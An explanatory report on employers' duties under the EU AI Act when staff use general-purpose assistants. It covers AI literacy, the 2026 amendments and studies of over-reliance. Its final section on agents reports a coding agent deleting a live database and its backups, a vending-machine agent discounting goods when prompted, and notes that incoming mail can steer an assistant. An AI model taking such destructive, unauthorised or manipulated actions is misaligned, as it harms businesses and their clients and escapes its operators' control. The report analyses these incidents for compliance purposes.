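# Duties of employers and other deployers under the EU AI Act when staff use general-purpose AI assistants

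## What the Act asks of an organisation that uses AI

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It is modelled on EU product safety law, which covers things like lifts and medical devices, so most of its duties fall on the companies that make and sell AI systems. A smaller set falls on the organisations that use those systems, which the Act calls deployers. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of these rules. In force since 27 July 2026, it softened one deployer duty and postponed the heaviest ones by sixteen months.

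For many employers, these duties now arise from the use of general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Claude. These assistants fit the Act awkwardly because it is modelled on products with a single purpose. The maker of a CV-screening program knows what customers will do with it and can work out in advance what might go wrong, but staff may use the same office assistant to summarise minutes and to rank job applicants.

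### Provider, deployer, assistant

Each party's duties under the Act depend on a few definitions in Article 3, which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces in their current wording. A provider is a person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges. A deployer is a person or organisation "using an AI system under its authority", unless the use is personal and non-professional.

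The Act also distinguishes AI models from the products built on them. A general-purpose AI model, such as one of OpenAI's GPT models, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build it into many different applications. A general-purpose AI system is a product that runs on such a model and can itself serve many purposes. "General-purpose assistant" is the everyday name for such a system when people use it by typing or speaking to it.

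An AI model and the system built on it can have different providers. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant inside Word, Outlook and Teams, relies heavily on OpenAI's models. OpenAI is the provider of those models, while Microsoft is the provider of the assistant because it integrates them and sells the result under its own name. Microsoft's documents are the ones that matter to the customer, because the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation determine the system's "intended purpose", on which much of the high-risk regime depends.

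An employer that buys licences for an assistant is normally a deployer. It uses the system professionally, through its staff, and has authority over that use because it decides who gets an account, what they may do with it and when to switch it off. It is not the provider, because it did not develop the system and the product carries someone else's name. On the natural reading, the deployer is the company rather than the clerk who types the question. Renting the assistant by the month instead of owning a copy makes no difference, since the definition concerns use and authority.

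An employee who pastes work documents into a private chatbot account is using it professionally, so the exclusion for personal use does not apply. But it is harder to say that the employer uses the system "under its authority" when it never chose the tool and may not know about it. A company that tolerates the habit probably has a weaker case for denying authority than one that forbids it and offers an alternative. A deployer can also become a provider, for instance by changing an assistant's intended purpose so that it becomes a high-risk system. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* sets out the much longer list of duties that then applies.

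Article 2 applies the Act to every deployer established in the EU, wherever the provider is based, and to providers and deployers outside the EU if the system's output is used in the EU. An American parent company that uses AI to screen applicants for its German subsidiary is therefore within scope. The same article does not change data protection law, chiefly the GDPR, and it lets member states keep or adopt rules that protect workers better. This matters in Germany, where works councils (the elected bodies that represent employees within a company) have a legal say over technical systems that can monitor staff.

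### The tiers

The Act sorts AI by risk, and a deployer's duties grow with the tier.

Article 5 bans some practices outright. Few of them have much to do with offices, but one bars employers from using AI to infer the emotions of people at work, for example from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The 2026 amendment added bans on AI that makes realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, and on AI that makes child sexual abuse material. According to the preamble, these new bans apply to deployers only when they use a system for the purpose of making such material. They do not cover accidental output or lawful use of a system whose provider left out safeguards it should have built, so a company does not breach these bans simply by licensing an assistant with weak filters.

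High-risk systems are legal but come under the strictest rules. The main list for office software is Annex III, which names sensitive areas such as education, credit and law enforcement. Its employment entry covers recruiting and selecting people, deciding on promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks on the basis of behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring or evaluating performance. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, and will rarely apply to an office assistant.

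The transparency duties in Article 50 depend on the kind of content or contact involved, so they can apply even when the stakes for any individual are low. A deployer must disclose that a deep fake is artificial. Deep fakes are AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that would falsely appear authentic. A deployer must also disclose that text is AI-written if it publishes the text to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

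The remaining tier covers most of what office staff do with an assistant, such as drafting letters, translating, summarising long documents and fixing spreadsheet formulas. For these uses, the Act places only one duty on deployers, the AI literacy duty in Article 4. AI literacy means the skills and understanding people need to use AI in an informed way and to know its risks. The duty also applies in the other tiers, so an employer with a high-risk system must meet it in addition to its other duties.

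An AI assistant as sold will usually fall in the lowest risk tier, because its provider markets it for general office work. But staff can use it for a higher-tier purpose without installing anything or asking anyone. This is a large part of why these products are hard to regulate under a law that classifies systems by intended purpose.

### The duties and their dates

| Article | What triggers it | What the deployer must do | Applies from |
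|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Staff, or others acting for the deployer, operate or use any AI system | Take measures to support their AI literacy | 2 February 2025; new wording since 27 July 2026 |
| 5 | A purpose on the list of banned practices | Refrain | 2 February 2025 for the original list |
| 50(3) | Permitted emotion recognition, or sorting people into categories by biometric data | Tell the people exposed to it | 2 August 2026 |
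| 50(4) | A deep fake, or published text on matters of public interest | Disclose that AI made or altered it | 2 August 2026 |
| 26 | Use of an Annex III high-risk system | Follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs | 2 December 2027 |
| 26(7) | An employer's use of a high-risk system at the workplace | Inform affected workers and their representatives beforehand | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems |
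| 26(11) | An Annex III system that makes decisions about people or helps to make them | Tell those people about it | 2 December 2027 |
| 27 | High-risk use by public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and certain lenders and insurers | Assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems |

The fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 will not apply to most private employers, because using AI to hire and manage staff does not bring an ordinary company within its scope. The GDPR separately requires a data protection impact assessment, a written risk assessment completed before risky processing of personal data. That duty covers many more organisations and already applies.

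Article 26(7) is the only duty in the table aimed specifically at employers. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 26*, employers must notify both workers and their representatives before putting the system into service or using it. This duty does not require their agreement, though a works council may be able to block or shape the system under national law.

Under Article 86, a person can demand an explanation when a deployer makes a decision about them based on an Annex III system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The 2026 amendment did not postpone this article, but it did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, on which the article depends. Article 86 will therefore probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

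The high-risk duties were originally due on 2 August 2026. *Article 26* on artificialintelligenceact.eu now lists 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The European Union gave two main reasons for the delay in the amendment's preamble. The technical standards that turn the Act's general requirements into testable ones were late, as was the guidance that might have stood in for them, and member states were late in setting up the national authorities that are to supervise the rules.

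Both reasons concern providers and governments more than employers. An employer does not need a technical standard to warn its staff that software will score them. But Article 26 begins with the duty to follow the provider's instructions for use, and those instructions are harder to write without a settled standard. That is a reason to postpone the two sets of duties together, but it means applicants and employees wait sixteen months longer for duties that mostly do not depend on any standard.

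During the delay, AI in hiring and staff management is still subject to the GDPR, anti-discrimination law, and the AI Act's bans and literacy duty. The transparency duties started on schedule in August 2026, with one short grace period for providers. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* notes that providers of content generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. National market surveillance authorities supervise ordinary deployers.

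### How many firms this concerns

The latest EU-wide figures, in Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026), show that 20% of businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025. Drawing on the same statistics, data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe* puts the share at 7.7% in 2021 and 8.1% in 2023, so nearly all of the growth came after 2023. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* lists Denmark at 42% and Romania at 5.2%. The most common use was analysing written language, one of the main tasks of an office assistant, at 11.8% of firms.

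National figures for 2026 suggest that the EU number is already well out of date. In Germany, 37% of firms with ten or more employees use AI this year, up from 26% in 2025, according to *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) from Destatis, the federal statistics office. Retail-News' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen in Deutschland nutzt inzwischen KI* (2026), which draws on the same release, gives 73% for large firms and 33% for small ones. AI use grew faster in Finland, where 55% of firms used it in spring 2026, up 17 points in a year, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026).

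These surveys measure whether a firm uses AI at all, which gives little indication of which tier of the Act applies to it. A Eurobarometer poll published in October 2026 gives a better indication. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports that 42% of the small, medium-sized and mid-cap firms surveyed use AI or "algorithmic management", meaning digital systems that help managers organise work or make decisions about staff. The 42% is not comparable with Eurostat's 20% because it includes systems with no AI. Among the users, 47% applied the tools to customer service and 36% to monitoring performance and productivity. Most called their use limited and experimental. Monitoring performance and productivity is close to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, although some of these firms' tools will fall outside the Act's definition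 of AI and others outside the high-risk category.

### A logistics company with one assistant

An invented but ordinary example is a logistics company in Germany with 600 employees that buys a single general-purpose assistant for all its office staff. Dispatchers, customer service, accounting, marketing and the personnel department get accounts, but drivers and warehouse workers do not. Statistics usually count firms with 250 or more employees as large, and AI use is not unusual for a large German firm. It is more unusual in the company's own industry, because transport and storage was among the sectors with the lowest use in 2025, generally below 12% across the EU according to data.europa.eu.

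When the accounts go live, the company becomes a deployer and owes its office staff measures to support their AI literacy. Nothing else in the table applies yet. Someone in the accounts department then has the assistant summarise a long contract. The IT department connects it to mailboxes and shared folders, which raises data protection questions that the AI Act mostly leaves to the GDPR. Marketing publishes a video with a synthetic driver who looks real, so Article 50 becomes relevant. The personnel department asks the assistant to rank 180 applicants for a handful of driving jobs, and a team leader asks it which dispatchers are the slowest. These last two uses fall within the employment entry of Annex III. From 2 December 2027, the company will have the duties of Article 26 for them or, if it has in effect changed the product's purpose, the longer list of duties for providers.

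Literacy training goes to the people who use the assistant, but any harm may fall on others. The applicants have no account, and the dispatchers may never see the prompt used to compare them.

An organisation can therefore comply with the Act without protecting its staff. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a practitioner's article for the IAPP, the professional association of privacy specialists, describes the test under Article 26 as whether an organisation can show "evidence of how each system is used, monitored, logged and escalated". This is sound advice for a company preparing for an inspection, but well-kept records might be enough to meet that standard. The logistics company could send its dispatchers a correct notice that software will help to evaluate them, file a copy, and go on evaluating them exactly as planned. The filed copy would be identical if the notice instead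 reached the works council in time, the council asked how the assistant measures slowness, and the company discovered that it had been penalising whoever gets the difficult routes.

The test for each duty is whether it changes what happens to the applicant, the dispatcher or the customer, or only what the company has on file. Europe has only a little early practice with the literacy and transparency duties, since the transparency duties are four months old. It has none with the high-risk duties, because no employer has yet had to comply with them. Evidence on the high-risk duties has to come from experiments with people who oversee automated advice, from data protection assessments that organisations have already done, and from comparable laws elsewhere, above all New York City's rules on automated hiring tools.

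## Drafting and summarising: the AI literacy duty

In a normal week, the logistics company's assistant mostly produces text. Customer service uses it to answer complaints about late deliveries, the accounts department uses it to summarise contracts, and a dispatcher uses it to turn rough notes into a report for a client. In a survey of more than 70,000 workers, the European Commission (2025) found that 30% of workers in the EU use AI tools such as chatbots, most often for text tasks like writing and translation. For its drafting and summarising, the company owes only the literacy duty in Article 4.

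An assistant can state an invented fact in the same tone as a real one, a failure usually known as hallucination. It can also leave an important clause out of a summary, and somebody who reads only the summary has no way of noticing.

### A report with invented sources

The best-known case of this kind comes from Australia, where the Act does not apply. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte delivered a report costing about A$440,000 to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations on the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found that the report cited works that do not exist and contained a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment. In October the department published a corrected version with 127 references, down from 141. It disclosed that the consultants had used a tool built on OpenAI's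 GPT-4o, which the department licensed and hosted. Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its fee. The department maintained that the findings and recommendations still stood.

That may be true, but readers of the first version could not tell which parts rested on real sources. Anyone who looked up the references would have caught the errors. Consultants in 2025 had probably heard that chatbots invent references, so somebody probably knew the risk and did not check. Article 4 is about what people know, and a company could comply with it fully and still send out a report like this one.

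### Article 4 before and after July 2026

The original Article 4, reproduced in the EU AI Office's *Living Repository of AI Literacy Practices* (2025), required providers and deployers to take measures to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and anyone else who operated or used AI systems on their behalf. Since 27 July 2026 they have had to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" of the same people, but need not guarantee any specific level of literacy for any individual. The rest of the wording is almost unchanged, and they must still take account of what their people already know, the context in which they will use the system, and the people on whom they will use it.

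The amendment changes less than it seems to. The phrase "to their best extent" never required a guarantee. The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers from 2025, had already said that companies did not have to measure employees' knowledge, obtain certificates or appoint an AI officer. On these points, the amendment mostly turns lenient guidance into law.

The duty no longer includes the word "sufficient". Suppose a customer service clerk sends out a letter citing a compensation rule that the assistant invented, and nobody had told the clerk this could happen. Under the old text, a market surveillance authority could argue that the clerk's ignorance showed an insufficient level of AI literacy. Now it would have to show that the company's measures were not a real attempt to build literacy. A link to a video that nobody opens might still fail that test, since the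 company has to consider what its staff know and what they use the system for. This reading has not yet been tested.

The new Article 4 keeps the AI literacy duty on providers and deployers. Under the first paragraph of the binding text in the Official Journal, they "shall take measures", and the second paragraph obliges the Commission and the member states to help companies fulfil that duty. Law firms have described the change in ways that are hard to reconcile. Steptoe reported that the obligation on providers and deployers stays in place in a softer form, and its account fits this text. Cooley told clients that the duty "shifts" from companies to a set-up in which the Commission and member states support and facilitate them, although it added that the substance of the obligation remains. An employer who read only the first half of Cooley's summary might wrongly conclude that it could stop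 training people.

### The attempt to move the duty to governments

The misreading is understandable, because the Commission originally proposed, on 19 November 2025, to replace the companies' duty with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage AI literacy. It called the existing rule an "unspecified obligation" and argued that the duty was ineffective because one solution did not suit all kinds of company, and that it burdened smaller firms in particular. It added that literacy should be a strategic priority whatever the law requires. The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment because it considered its amendments technical and saw no options worth comparing. "Technical" is an odd description of a change that would have freed every company in the EU from this duty, the only one under the Act that applied to most of them.

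The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, objected within two months. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), adopted on 20 January, they asked the legislators to keep the duty on companies because it raises ethical and social awareness of AI's benefits and risks. In the accompanying press release, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) wrote that any new duty on governments should "complement, not replace" the responsibilities of the organisations that build and use the systems.

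The member states at first sided with the Commission. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a compromise text of 12 February, still gave the duty to governments, and left the training duties for high-risk systems in Article 26(2) unaffected. In a legal analysis of the original Act, Cabral (2025) explains that Article 4 calls for a reasonable understanding among everyone who uses AI at work, while Article 26(2) requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system have the competence, training and authority to do so. The Council's plan would therefore have left a company that used its assistant only for letters and reports with no training duty under the Act.

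The European Parliament's negotiating position of March 2026 kept an AI literacy duty on companies, and the agreement of May 2026 followed the Parliament on this point. The final text is a compromise in which companies keep a weaker duty and governments get a duty to support them. The data protection authorities had also asked for both duties, but wanted the companies' duty to stay at its original strength.

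### Whether the reasons hold up

The legislators gave their reasons in recital 8 of the amendment, most of which comes from the Commission's proposal. They repeated that the duty burdens smaller enterprises and that literacy should be a priority "regardless of regulatory obligations and potential sanctions". They dropped the claim that a general duty is ineffective, which would have been hard to reconcile with keeping one, and wrote instead that "stringent obligations to ensure a sufficient level" would not suit every kind of provider and deployer.

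This is a weak argument against the old Article 4, because nobody had prescribed a uniform solution. The old text already required companies to fit their measures to their people and their use of AI, and the Commission said in its 2025 answers that there was no one-size-fits-all training and that the AI Office would not impose strict requirements.

A better complaint was that the rule was vague. A haulier with twelve office staff could not find out what "sufficient" meant, so the safe course was to buy a training package, whether or not staff learned anything from it. Under the new sentence about individual levels, the haulier no longer has to fear that one employee's ignorance puts it in breach, but it still isn't told what to do. Velasco, Pal and Schneider (2026) made the same criticism in *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, an August brief from the European think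 tank interface. They argue that the softer wording reduces companies' legal exposure and leaves literacy as undefined in practice as before.

The argument that the duty is burdensome depends on how much it demands of a firm that uses an assistant only to write letters. Companies asked the Commission whether Article 4 applies when employees use ChatGPT to write advertisements or translate text. The Commission said that it does, and that the staff "should be informed about the specific risks, for example hallucination". A firm could do that in an hour. Finding out that this is enough may take longer, which is a real burden for a firm without a lawyer, but clearer guidance would have removed that burden just as well as a weaker duty. The Commission expected its proposal to save between €297 million and €433 million, but that estimate covers every change in the package, so it does not show that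 Article 4 in particular was expensive.

Even if AI literacy should be a priority with or without a legal duty, the duty matters for companies that would not otherwise train their staff, and it adds little burden for those that would. Velasco and colleagues point out that companies train people mainly to get more out of the tools, whereas the legislators wanted people to recognise when the tools fail. The recital does not address this difference. A company can have a strong commercial reason to teach prompting but less reason to teach staff to question the output.

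The data protection authorities defended the old duty by asserting that it raises awareness, and the Commission asserted that it was ineffective, but neither cited a study of whether staff in trained companies catch more errors. The simpler case for keeping some duty on companies is that the employer decides who gets an account and for what purpose, and a government cannot know that accounting staff in one firm have started relying on summaries of contracts they have not read.

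### What the logistics company has to do

The most useful current guidance for a German employer is *AI literacy* from the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's federal network regulator, which has updated it to the 2026 wording. The regulator asks companies to ensure a general understanding of AI, consider whether they are providers or deployers, look at the risks of the particular system in its context, and keep up with changes. These points closely follow the Commission's 2025 answers, which suggests that the regulator does not expect the amendment to change much in practice. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published its guide to AI literacy in early 2025, before the amendment. It recommends a cycle of identifying AI systems and their users, setting goals, carrying out measures and evaluating them. A Dutch employer can still follow this cycle, as long as it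 treats any reference to a "sufficient" level as outdated.

The company should first list who uses the assistant and for what. Drivers and warehouse workers do not use it, so Article 4 does not cover them, even though the Act's definition of AI literacy also mentions the people whom AI systems affect. A plausible list for the office staff follows.

| Staff | Typical use | What can go wrong | What they need to know |
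|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Replies to complaints | The letter promises compensation or cites a rule that does not exist | Check every commitment, rule and amount against the company's own terms |
| Accounts | Summaries of contracts | The summary omits an exception or a deadline | Read the original clauses on price, liability and termination |
| Dispatchers | Reports to clients from rough notes | The assistant fills a gap in the notes with a likely time or cause of delay | Compare each time and figure with the transport records |
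| Managers | Decisions based on summaries that others made | Nobody in the chain has read the source | Ask who checked it, and how |

Managers who only read an assistant's output are easy to leave out of training. Article 4 covers people who deal with the operation and use of AI systems, so it may not apply to these managers. Training them is still sensible because they are often the last people who could stop a bad report.

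Velasco and colleagues propose a finer division. Everyone under the organisation's remit would get baseline training on what AI is, which systems the organisation uses, and generic risks such as fabricated output, bias and data exposure. People whose role requires them to use AI would also learn how a particular system fails, how to verify its output and when to escalate a problem. A third tier would cover those who operate or oversee high-risk systems. Staff who use chatbots only incidentally would stay at the baseline, and would move up once that use became integral to their job. This is workable, but how often people use a chatbot is a poor guide to the harm they could do with it. A finance director who asks for a contract summary twice a year can do more damage than a clerk who drafts forty letters a day, and the clerk gets more practice at spotting mistakes.

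The company may choose the format of its AI literacy measures. Neither the Act nor the Bundesnetzagentur requires a formal course, an external certificate or an AI officer. But the Commission warned in 2025 that only asking staff to read a system's instructions for use might be "ineffective and insufficient". A session of an hour or two per department, built around real letters and contracts in which the assistant made mistakes, would probably do more than a general lecture on machine learning. The company would repeat the session when the product changes, which for office assistants now happens several times a year.

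Article 4 does not mention records, but the Bundesnetzagentur recommends recording the type, content and length of each measure and who took part. Its reason is that if poorly trained staff cause harm, the gap in their training can count as a breach of the company's duty of care. The Commission's answers made a similar point, adding that the Act itself creates no right to compensation, so a claim would have to rest on national law. Austria's regulator, RTR, noted before the amendment that the Act sets no administrative penalty of its own for breaches of Article 4, so fines depend on each member state. For the logistics company, a page per department would be enough, as long as it also records why each group got the training it did, since an attendance list shows only who was present.

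The Commission has also collected examples from other companies, but they are of limited help. The EU AI Office's collection of April 2025 contains 28 practices from companies that had signed the AI Pact, a voluntary pledge to prepare for the Act. More than half of these companies work in technology or telecommunications, and none work in transport. The first entry comes from AI & Partners, a small Dutch firm that uses a scanner designed to help organisations comply with the AI Act. It called the impact of its programme "substantial" but gave no figures. By 19 November 2025, the day the Commission proposed to scrap the companies' duty, the relaunched collection had more than 40 examples, according to the European Digital Innovation Hubs Network's *Updated Repository of AI Literacy Practices* (2025). The European Commission's *Living repository to foster learning and exchange on AI literacy*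 (2025) warns that copying a practice does not create a presumption of compliance and that publication implies neither endorsement nor evaluation. Under the amended Article 4, the Commission must go further and publish practical examples of how to comply.

### Contractors and agencies

The duty covers "other persons" who deal with AI systems on the company's behalf. In its 2025 answers, the Commission gave contractors, service providers and clients as examples, and the Bundesnetzagentur still counts the first two. If the logistics company brings in three temporary workers for the Christmas peak and gives them accounts, it must take the same measures for them as for its own clerks. In the Commission's view, whether it should also write AI literacy into its supplier contracts depends on the type of system and the risk.

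The case is less clear when an outside translation agency uses its own assistant. The agency is itself a deployer and must train its own staff. The logistics company has no control over which tool the agency uses, so it is hard to argue that the translators are dealing with an AI system on the company's behalf. The company can still require in the contract that a named person check the translation against the original.

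Deloitte's Australian report shows how the two situations can overlap. The client hosted the tool, and the consultants used it to write the client's report. If the client had been a ministry in an EU country, it would probably have owed the duty because it ran the system and the consultants were working on its behalf. Deloitte would probably have owed it too, because its own staff were using AI professionally. Each could have assumed that the other was meeting the duty.

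### Staff who use their own accounts

Some of the company's employees will prefer the chatbot on their own phone to the one the company pays for, and drivers have no company account at all. Researchers who surveyed 32,352 employees in 47 countries wrote on Startup Daily that a concerning number upload sensitive information to public tools, rely on answers without checking them, and hide their AI use. In the full report, by the University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025), 66% said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it. These figures are self-reported, and employees who hide AI use from a manager may also hide some of it from a survey, so the true figures could be higher.

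It is unsettled whether Article 4 covers employees' use of private AI accounts for work, since it is doubtful that an employer has authority over a tool it never chose. Yet an employee who drafts a company letter in a private account is clearly using AI on the company's behalf. The Commission's answer about ChatGPT and advertising text does not distinguish between accounts the employer pays for and other accounts. A careful employer will assume that the duty applies wherever it knows about such use or could easily have found out.

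Employers usually forbid private accounts, mainly because confidential data could leave the company. A ban can undermine AI literacy measures, because the Bundesnetzagentur asks companies to establish first which people use which AI systems, and staff who expect a reprimand will not tell. A company that wants an honest list would do better to ask without threatening anyone, provide an approved assistant to those who have a use for it, and cover private tools in the same training session as the official one. One session can cover both because the rule that a person must check a summary against its source applies to any chatbot.

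### Whether training improves judgement

According to Velasco and colleagues, there is no published evidence yet that any company or government AI literacy programme achieves the aim of Article 4. They attribute this partly to companies training for productivity and partly to a market in which nobody has to show that a course works. Measurement is also a problem. A systematic review they cite, Lintner (2024), found that the validated tests of AI literacy were designed for students and the general population, and that few had been checked beyond basic validity.

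No experiment has tested Article 4 itself, but several bear on the idea behind it. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, 2023) is the early reference point. It randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus a short introduction to writing good prompts. On ordinary consulting tasks, those with GPT-4 worked faster and produced better answers. The researchers designed one further task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. Participants had to recommend which of a company's brands deserved investment, and the spreadsheet supported one answer while details in the interview notes supported another.

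On that task, about 84% of the consultants without AI gave the correct answer, compared with about 70% of those with GPT-4 and about 60% of those who had both GPT-4 and the introduction. The introduction may have made people more confident in the tool without making them better at doubting it, though the experiment could not settle this. The introduction also mostly covered how to use GPT-4 well, so it was closer to the productivity training that companies buy than to what the legislators had in mind. Current assistants would probably solve the brand problem, so the 2023 result is evidence about people more than about today's products.

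Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested something closer to the AI literacy measures in Article 4. They randomly assigned high school students to read or not read a text about ChatGPT's limits and proper use. The students then solved maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Overall, students accepted wrong suggestions 52.1% of the time, and the text did not significantly reduce this. Students who had read it also ignored more of the correct suggestions. The general warning apparently made them more suspicious without helping them tell good advice from bad. The experiment was small and involved teenagers solving puzzles, so it is limited evidence about accounts staff. Still, many employers will hand out a page of warnings to comply with Article 4.

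Longer training does not make people immune to AI errors either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with the help of recommendations from GPT-4o. One group, whose recommendations contained planted errors in three of the six cases, scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with error-free advice. Part of the gap may come from losing good advice on three cases rather than from following bad advice, and because every doctor had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. It does show that experienced professionals could still be misled by confidently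 stated AI errors after 20 hours of training, which is far more than employers are likely to give staff who use AI to write letters.

Knowing about AI may also make people overrate themselves. Fernandes, Villa, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, had 246 people solve logic problems from the American law school admission test with ChatGPT. Participants scored about three points above the norm but overestimated their results by about four points. Those with higher AI literacy judged their own performance less accurately. This is a correlation based on a questionnaire, and the study did not train participants in AI literacy.

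Training can help people in other ways. In *Training for Technology*, Chen and Bao (2026) gave 164 law students an exam under three conditions: no AI, optional access to a language model, or optional access after about ten minutes of training. Training raised the share who used the model from 26% to 41%, and the trained students scored roughly a third of a letter grade higher than those who had access without training. The estimates suggest that most of the gain came from more students using the model, with less evidence that training helped them use it better. Employers would welcome this productivity effect, which Velasco and colleagues also describe, but it does not show whether the students would have noticed an invented case.

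Limited evidence, mostly from people who are not office workers, suggests that practice on the actual task works better than general awareness sessions. An accounts clerk, for example, needs to learn which clauses to read in the original. Nobody seems to have followed trained employees over months, so it is unknown whether the benefit lasts. Checking may also become harder to sustain as assistants improve, because people who find one mistake in two hundred summaries have little reason to keep looking.

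The logistics company could test whether its training works with little effort. It could slip known errors into a few dozen summaries, count how many its accounts staff catch, train them and count again. Article 4 does not require this. Under the old text, a cautious lawyer might even have advised against it, because a poor result would have been a written record that the staff's literacy was not sufficient. The company now runs less risk in testing its training because it has no specific level of literacy to guarantee, and this may be the best argument for the change.

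## Assistants connected to company data and systems

The logistics company's assistant becomes far more useful when the IT department connects it to mailboxes and shared folders. A dispatcher can ask what a client agreed to in March instead of searching for the email. Some months later, the company also lets the assistant send messages, change delivery slots in the planning system and run short programs that clean up data. The product and its users are the same, but a mistake can now disrupt deliveries or damage data as well as spoil a letter.

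When an assistant only drafts letters, a clerk must send each one before it can harm anyone. An assistant that can read company data can cause harm even when its answers are correct, by showing staff information they should not see. It usually has the same permissions as the person using it, and these are often wider than anyone intended. For example, a salary list saved in the wrong shared folder years ago may have stayed private mainly because nobody looked there. An assistant that searches every folder may find it when a colleague asks what dispatchers earn.

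An assistant that can act without a clerk's approval can send 300 customers the wrong delivery time before anyone has read the message. Outsiders can also try to steer the assistant through the incoming mail it reads, because language models do not reliably separate the material they work on from instructions they should follow. Such an attempt can do more damage the more the assistant can read and change.

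An assistant that acts in this way is usually called an AI agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as systems that break a goal into steps, use outside software such as email or databases, carry out intermediate steps without asking, change things outside themselves, and adjust their plan to the results. Some agents need a person's approval for every action and others for none. In many products the customer chooses between these settings, so the company using the agent has considerable influence over how dangerous it is.

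### Three incidents

In January 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot customers noticed that its chat feature was summarising emails they had labelled confidential, despite rules that should have kept such messages away from Copilot. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes an advisory of 3 February in which Microsoft attributed the fault to a "code issue" affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders. DIGIT reported that inboxes were unaffected, although the sent and draft folders could hold whole threads, including messages from other people. Microsoft began to roll out a fix in early February and had not finished by mid-month, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* (2026). Britain's National Health Service was among the organisations that flagged the problem. Microsoft did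 not disclose how many customers were affected.

None of these accounts identifies a person who suffered harm. The summaries drew on the user's own drafts and sent mail, so the person reading them had usually written some of the emails. But the customers had decided that certain mail should not go through the assistant, and for weeks it did, even though they had configured everything correctly. Microsoft's description of the error as a "non-issue", reported in CPO Magazine's *Bug in Copilot AI Tool Creates Summaries of Confidential Emails*, is therefore too generous. Only Microsoft could repair the fault, though a customer who noticed it could report it and switch the feature off.

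The second incident did much more damage. PocketOS, an American company that makes software for car rental firms, lost its live database in April 2026. According to its founder, Jeremy Crane, the coding agent Cursor deleted the data in about nine seconds (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). The agent was running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The same command to Railway, the hosting company, also wiped the backups, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that the disruption lasted more than 30 hours and effectively stopped business for some clients.

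Much of the harm therefore fell on rental firms that had no say in how PocketOS used the agent. The harm ended when Railway recovered the data, apparently in full. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported that Railway also broadened its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours. The details come mainly from Crane, who had reason to blame his suppliers, but Railway's recovery of the data confirms that the deletion happened. A delay on deletions would have limited the damage because it does not depend on the agent's judgement.

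In a milder case, Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine for its own staff in 2025, choosing stock, setting prices and trying to make a profit. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the agent sold metal cubes below cost and offered steep discounts when employees prompted it, and that the machine had lost money by the end of the month. Anthropic tried again with better models and more supervision, including a second agent acting as chief executive, and results in its own offices improved substantially. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

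The sums at the newspaper were trivial, probably more because the task was small than because of the supervision. But asking was enough, and nobody had to break into anything. A customer service assistant authorized to grant refunds would deal all day with people who have a reason to ask for them.

It is hard to say how common such cases are. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* covers 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells tools for controlling agents, and a failure rate can't be calculated from a count of failures without knowing how many agents are in use.

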